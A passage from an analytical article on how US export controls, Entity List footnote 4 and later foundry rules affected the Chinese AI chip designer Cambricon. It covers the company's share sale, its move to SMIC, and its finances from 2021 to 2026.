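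Later controls would keep most of Cambricon's business away from TSMC even without footnote 4. In October 2023 BIS dropped the data threshold, which companies had used to design chips around the rules, and added a test of performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. A data-center chip with a score between 2,400 and 4,800 was now controlled if its density was at least 1.6. The Siyuan 290, which the 2022 controls had not covered, has a score of 4,096. Standard lithography machines cannot print a chip larger than about 858 square millimeters, so its density must be about 4.8 or more, well above the new threshold.

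The same package put Biren, Moore Threads and their subsidiaries, 13 organizations in all, on the Entity List with footnote 4, according to Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023). Cambricon's main rivals among Chinese start-ups thus lost access to foreign foundries ten months after Cambricon did.

TSMC's Chinese business shrank again after a scandal involving another customer. In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made chip inside one of Huawei's AI processors, according to Fortune's *TSMC cuts off customer secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024). Huawei said it had not produced chips through TSMC since the 2020 rules took effect. The chip matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese designer linked to the bitcoin-mining company Bitmain. Sophgo denied any business with Huawei, but TSMC suspended shipments to it, according to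 Clarke's *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find*.

Sophgo was not on the Entity List at the time, which exposed a weakness in footnote 4. The rule depends on the foundry knowing who will end up with the chips, and a listed company can conceal its role by ordering through an unlisted one. There is no public evidence that Cambricon obtained wafers this way.

Nover's *The US tells TSMC to cut off China* reports that the Commerce Department responded with a letter ordering TSMC to stop shipping certain chips of 7 nanometers or below to Chinese customers from 11 November 2024. The order covered chips for AI accelerators and graphics processors, according to Evertiq, an electronics news site that cited Reuters. It applied even to customers not on any list, so coming off the Entity List would not have restored Cambricon's supply of 7-nanometer AI chips.

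In January 2025 BIS turned this into a general rule for foundries. A foundry must now assume that any processor at 14 or 16 nanometers or below is a restricted AI chip unless it can show otherwise. An approved chip designer can vouch for its own product, but a company headquartered in China does not qualify. The other main way to show that a chip is not restricted is for the foundry or an approved packaging company to confirm that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. TSMC began applying new restrictions to Chinese designers on 31 January, according to PhoneArena's *TSMC stops shipping powerful GPU chips to China* (2025).

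According to Kang, the Siyuan 290 has 46 billion transistors, so it would fail this test, and a more powerful successor would normally have even more. If Cambricon were removed from the Entity List, it could probably go back to TSMC for small edge chips if an approved company packaged them. It could also buy American design software again under the ordinary rules for Chinese customers. It would still need a Chinese foundry or a US license for its main data-center products.

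## What Cambricon said and did, and how its business fared

Cambricon did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the listing, and its shares opened 6% lower in Shanghai on 16 December 2022. It gave its first detailed account in February 2023, in papers for a share sale it had been preparing since the previous summer. It warned about the cost of new suppliers but said that the listing would not seriously damage its research or competitiveness because it had developed its core technology itself.

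This was milder than the prospectus of 10 December 2022, published five days before the US announcement. Cambricon had warned in that prospectus that more friction between China and the United States could considerably harm its new products and supply chain. It removed the passage in February, after the US announcement.

Cambricon was asking investors for money, so it had a reason to sound calm. It was somewhat franker in its later annual reports, where it described the listing as a risk to the stability of its supplies.

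### The share sale

Cambricon's board cut the size of the share sale by a third on 15 December, the day of the US announcement, but the timing suggests that the cut was not a reaction to it. The directors met at 2 p.m. in Beijing, when it was 1 a.m. in Washington and BIS had not yet announced anything. They cited the regulators' review of the sale and the company's own circumstances as reasons.

| Use of the money (million yuan) | Before | After |
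|---|---|---|
| "Advanced process" chips (5 nm or newer) | 809.7 | 717.7 |
| "Stable process" chips (7 nm or older) | 1,408.3 | 699.7 |
| Processor technology for new applications | 219.0 | 219.0 |
| Working capital | 35.5 | 35.5 |
| Total | 2,472.4 | 1,671.9 |

The directors may have suspected that US action was coming. Reuters had reported the day before that the US was preparing changes to its lists, and the board met at such short notice that the directors had to waive the usual notice period. But nearly all of the reduction fell on the stable-process project, which covered three edge chips for products such as robots, industrial computers and televisions. A board worried about losing TSMC would probably have cut the advanced chips first.

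The amounts suggest that the board was instead responding to the Shanghai exchange. In a letter of 24 November, the exchange had questioned whether Cambricon needed the money and how it planned to account for development costs. Cambricon wanted to capitalize some of them, which means recording them as an asset and spreading the expense over several years. Only the stable-process project had costs to be capitalized, totaling 709 million yuan, and the board cut that project's share of the proceeds by the same amount.

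Planned spending on the projects stayed at 2.89 billion yuan, so Cambricon had to find more of the money elsewhere. It completed the share sale in April 2023, issuing 13.8 million shares at 121.10 yuan each, according to its notices in China Securities Journal (2023). That was nearly twice the 2020 offering price. Cambricon could still raise money from Chinese investors after being added to the Entity List, and those investors were excited about AI following the release of ChatGPT. But the money could not buy access to a 5-nanometer foundry, and the chips Cambricon has reportedly sold in volume since then are 7-nanometer designs.

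### Two lean years

Cambricon's revenue barely changed in 2022 and 2023, while its loss widened in the first year and shrank in the second. The table gives results from its filings, including the profit or loss attributable to shareholders. The figures for the first quarter of 2026 are the nine-month totals minus the other two quarters.

| Period | Revenue (million yuan) | Net profit or loss (million yuan) |
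|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 721 | −825 |
| 2022 | 729 | −1,257 |
| 2023 | 709 | −848 |
| 2024 | 1,174 | −452 |
| 2025 | 6,497 | 2,059 |
| January–March 2026 | 2,885 | 1,013 |
| April–June 2026 | 3,111 | 1,298 |
| July–September 2026 | 3,531 | 1,404 |

Cambricon's 2022 result depended on the Nanjing computing center. The company expected 457 to 472 million yuan from clusters that year, but had booked only 12 million by the end of September. It evidently had enough chips to deliver the Nanjing equipment around the time of the listing. Sales of cloud chips and cards, however, almost stopped. Its forecast implies 10 to 18 million yuan in the last quarter, down from an average of 69 million a quarter in the first three. The listing came too late in the quarter to explain most of that drop, but Cambricon may have been keeping its chips for Nanjing.

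Cambricon's workforce then shrank from roughly 1,500 in 2022 to 980 at the end of 2024. By April 2023, 160 of the 641 people in its 2021 share plan had left, as had 52 of the 169 who received shares under an older plan in December 2021. Some of them left before Cambricon was added to the Entity List. In July 2023 the South China Morning Post reported that Cambricon had laid off half the staff of SingGo, its subsidiary for self-driving car chips, to cut costs.

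Cambricon's research spending rose from 1.14 billion yuan in 2021 to 1.52 billion in 2022, then fell to 1.12 billion in 2023. The listing probably contributed to the cuts, since there is little reason to pay engineers to design chips that no foundry will make. But after years of heavy losses, the company would probably have had to cut spending anyway.

### The Siyuan 590 and the move to SMIC

Chen Tianshi had told a Shanghai conference in September 2022 that Cambricon was developing its next data-center chip, the Siyuan 590. Cambricon had probably designed the chip for TSMC's process, in which case the listing forced its engineers to redo the layout for another foundry. The company has said very little about the timing of any redesign. Its sales suggest that the 590 did not ship in large numbers until late 2024. Cambricon's revenue was about 185 million yuan in the first nine months of that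 year and almost a billion in the last three, when it made its first quarterly profit.

The most detailed account of production is a December 2025 Bloomberg report, summarized by Tom's Hardware, that cited unnamed people. It said that Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000 AI chips in 2026, including up to 300,000 of the Siyuan 590 and its successor, the 690. SMIC would make them on its 7-nanometer "N+2" process, but only about 20% of the chips on a wafer worked. Cambricon said that the reports then circulating about its products, customers, supplies and production plans were false.

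At a 20% yield, Cambricon would have to pay for five chips to get one it could sell, and the four failed chips would use up scarce capacity at SMIC.

Revenue so far suggests that Cambricon will miss the reported target of 500,000 chips. If revenue in the last quarter of 2026 matches the third, the year's total will be about 13 billion yuan, or 26,000 yuan (less than 4,000 dollars) per chip at that target. That is very little for a data-center accelerator, so Cambricon is either delivering far fewer chips than Bloomberg's sources expected or selling many cheap models.

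Memory is also a constraint because the United States has restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to all of China since December 2024. A Chinese chip designer now needs a domestic source, old stock or a chip that works with slower memory. Cambricon does not disclose which memory the 590 and 690 use or who supplies it.

### Profits and a growing pile of inventory

Cambricon became profitable because its revenue grew much faster than its research costs. According to its third-quarter report, *2026年第三季度报告* (2026), Cambricon spent 1.23 billion yuan on research in the first nine months of 2026. That was not much more than it spent in all of 2021, but research costs had fallen from 158% of revenue to 13%. Subsidies explain little of the profit, since the report lists 123 million yuan in one-off government grants against a nine-month profit of 3.7 billion yuan.

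Cambricon's inventories stood at 493 million yuan in September 2022, before it was added to the Entity List. They reached 1.8 billion at the end of 2024, 4.9 billion a year later and 11.7 billion in September 2026. In the first nine months of 2026, prepayments to suppliers rose from 745 million yuan to 3 billion, according to *AI芯片需求持续释放，寒武纪Q3营收同比增长104.47%，净利润增147.74%* (Li, 2026). Over the same period, the bills Cambricon had issued to suppliers but not yet paid rose from 351 million yuan to nearly 5 billion.

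China Securities Journal's *国产AI芯片龙头，业绩同比增长147%，存货超百亿元* (2026) took these figures as a sign that Cambricon was reserving large amounts of its suppliers' production capacity. Doing so makes sense for a company that has already lost one foundry and competes with Huawei for another. It would also explain why cash fell by about 600 million yuan in the third quarter despite record profits.

But some of the inventory may be chips that Cambricon is struggling to sell. Inventory is normally recorded at cost, and Cambricon's is more than three times the third quarter's revenue. The balance sheet does not separate wafers and memory from finished cards. Customers had paid only 141 million yuan in advance, down from 188 million in June, so Cambricon bears nearly all of the risk. It has misjudged demand before, when its edge-chip customer cut orders in 2022.

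Growth has also slowed. Third-quarter revenue was double that of a year earlier but only 13.5% higher than in the second quarter. Cambricon set a revenue target of at least 100 billion yuan for 2026 to 2028, according to *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍，营收95亿元、存货116亿元* (Zheng, 2026). After 9.5 billion in the first three quarters, it would need to average about 10 billion a quarter over the remaining nine, nearly three times its best quarter so far.

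Cambricon's share price fell 37% between its high in late June and 23 October 2026. The company was still worth 586 billion yuan, almost 23 times its value at the 2020 offering.

### Why sales recovered

Cambricon attributes the growth to winning new markets and helping customers put AI to use, an explanation that almost any AI chip company could give. Outside accounts put more weight on the Chinese market. Yicai Global's *Cambricon Announces Record Third-Quarter Results Amid AI Boom* (2026) credits the AI boom and strong demand for homegrown chips, and Peddie (2026) gives a similar explanation in *Cambricon doubles revenue on domestic AI demand*. Neither distinguishes customers who prefer Chinese chips from those who cannot get anything else.

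The US limits on Nvidia helped Cambricon, since Nvidia had dominated its main market. A year after the controls on the A100, the United States barred the weaker versions Nvidia had designed for Chinese buyers, and in April 2025 it began to require a license for the H20, the next chip Nvidia had adapted to the rules. But these limits cannot fully explain the recovery. Cambricon's revenue fell slightly in 2023, the first full year of the controls, and rose sharply in late 2024, when Chinese companies could still buy the H20 without a license.

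Pressure from Beijing fits the timing better. In September 2024, Cambricon's shares rose by the daily limit of 20% after reports that the government was pressing Chinese companies to choose local chips over Nvidia's. In 2025, Chinese officials discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20 even after Washington agreed to allow them again. A buyer that expects either government to cut off its supply of Nvidia chips has a reason to adapt its software to a Chinese chip, even a slower one.

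Cambricon's high sales volume came from internet companies. Bloomberg's sources said that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, accounted for more than half of Cambricon's orders. If so, Cambricon has gone from depending on a new city every year to depending on one very large customer. Chinese internet companies were also running far more AI models for the public than in 2022. Much of this work is inference, which is usually easier to move to a new chip than training.

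Cambricon's designs must have been good enough to win these orders, since its competitors benefited from the same pressure to buy Chinese chips. Hygon, which sells both ordinary processors and AI chips, increased its revenue by 58% in the first nine months of 2026, according to China Securities Journal. MetaX, a younger designer of AI chips, expected growth of between 106% and 151%, compared with Cambricon's 107%. Rising demand has therefore lifted the whole sector, and Cambricon stands out more for its profitability than for its growth. It kept 39% of its revenue as profit, compared with 19% at Hygon and about 23% at MetaX. Some of that margin may reflect high prices in a market with few alternatives, so it is only modest evidence that Cambricon's chips are better.

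### Did the controls hurt or help?

The strongest evidence that the listing hurt Cambricon is the two-year gap between the announcement of the Siyuan 590 in September 2022 and the surge in sales. Demand for AI chips grew rapidly in those years, and Cambricon missed most of it. If Cambricon had still been able to use TSMC, it would probably have had the chip sooner, in larger numbers and with much less waste, and it could have pursued some of its 5-nanometer plans. It is now competing for capacity at a foundry that is still struggling with 7 nanometers.

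The Entity List entry may have caused only part of this damage, because the stricter limits of October 2023 and the later foundry rules would have kept Cambricon's main chips out of TSMC anyway. The listing therefore took away perhaps one to two years of access for those chips and added the expense of moving early. The early start may even have helped Cambricon somewhat, because rivals such as Biren and Moore Threads had to make the same change ten months later.

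The argument that export controls helped Cambricon rests on the size of the market Nvidia lost. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said they had spurred Chinese competitors. That October he put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips at zero, down from 95%. Huang had an interest in seeing the controls lifted, but Cambricon's results support part of his argument. Its revenue in a single quarter of 2026 was five times the 709 million yuan it made in all of 2023. Few customers would probably have chosen its chips if Nvidia's best products had been freely available.

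These two arguments concern different policies. The listing restricted the chips Cambricon could make, while the controls on Nvidia and Beijing's pressure on buyers increased demand for them. The United States could have limited Nvidia's sales without listing Cambricon, and Cambricon would probably then have grown sooner. Its success since 2024 is therefore poor evidence that the listing did it no harm. That success does show that Cambricon could survive losing TSMC when it had a domestic foundry, patient investors and customers with few alternatives.
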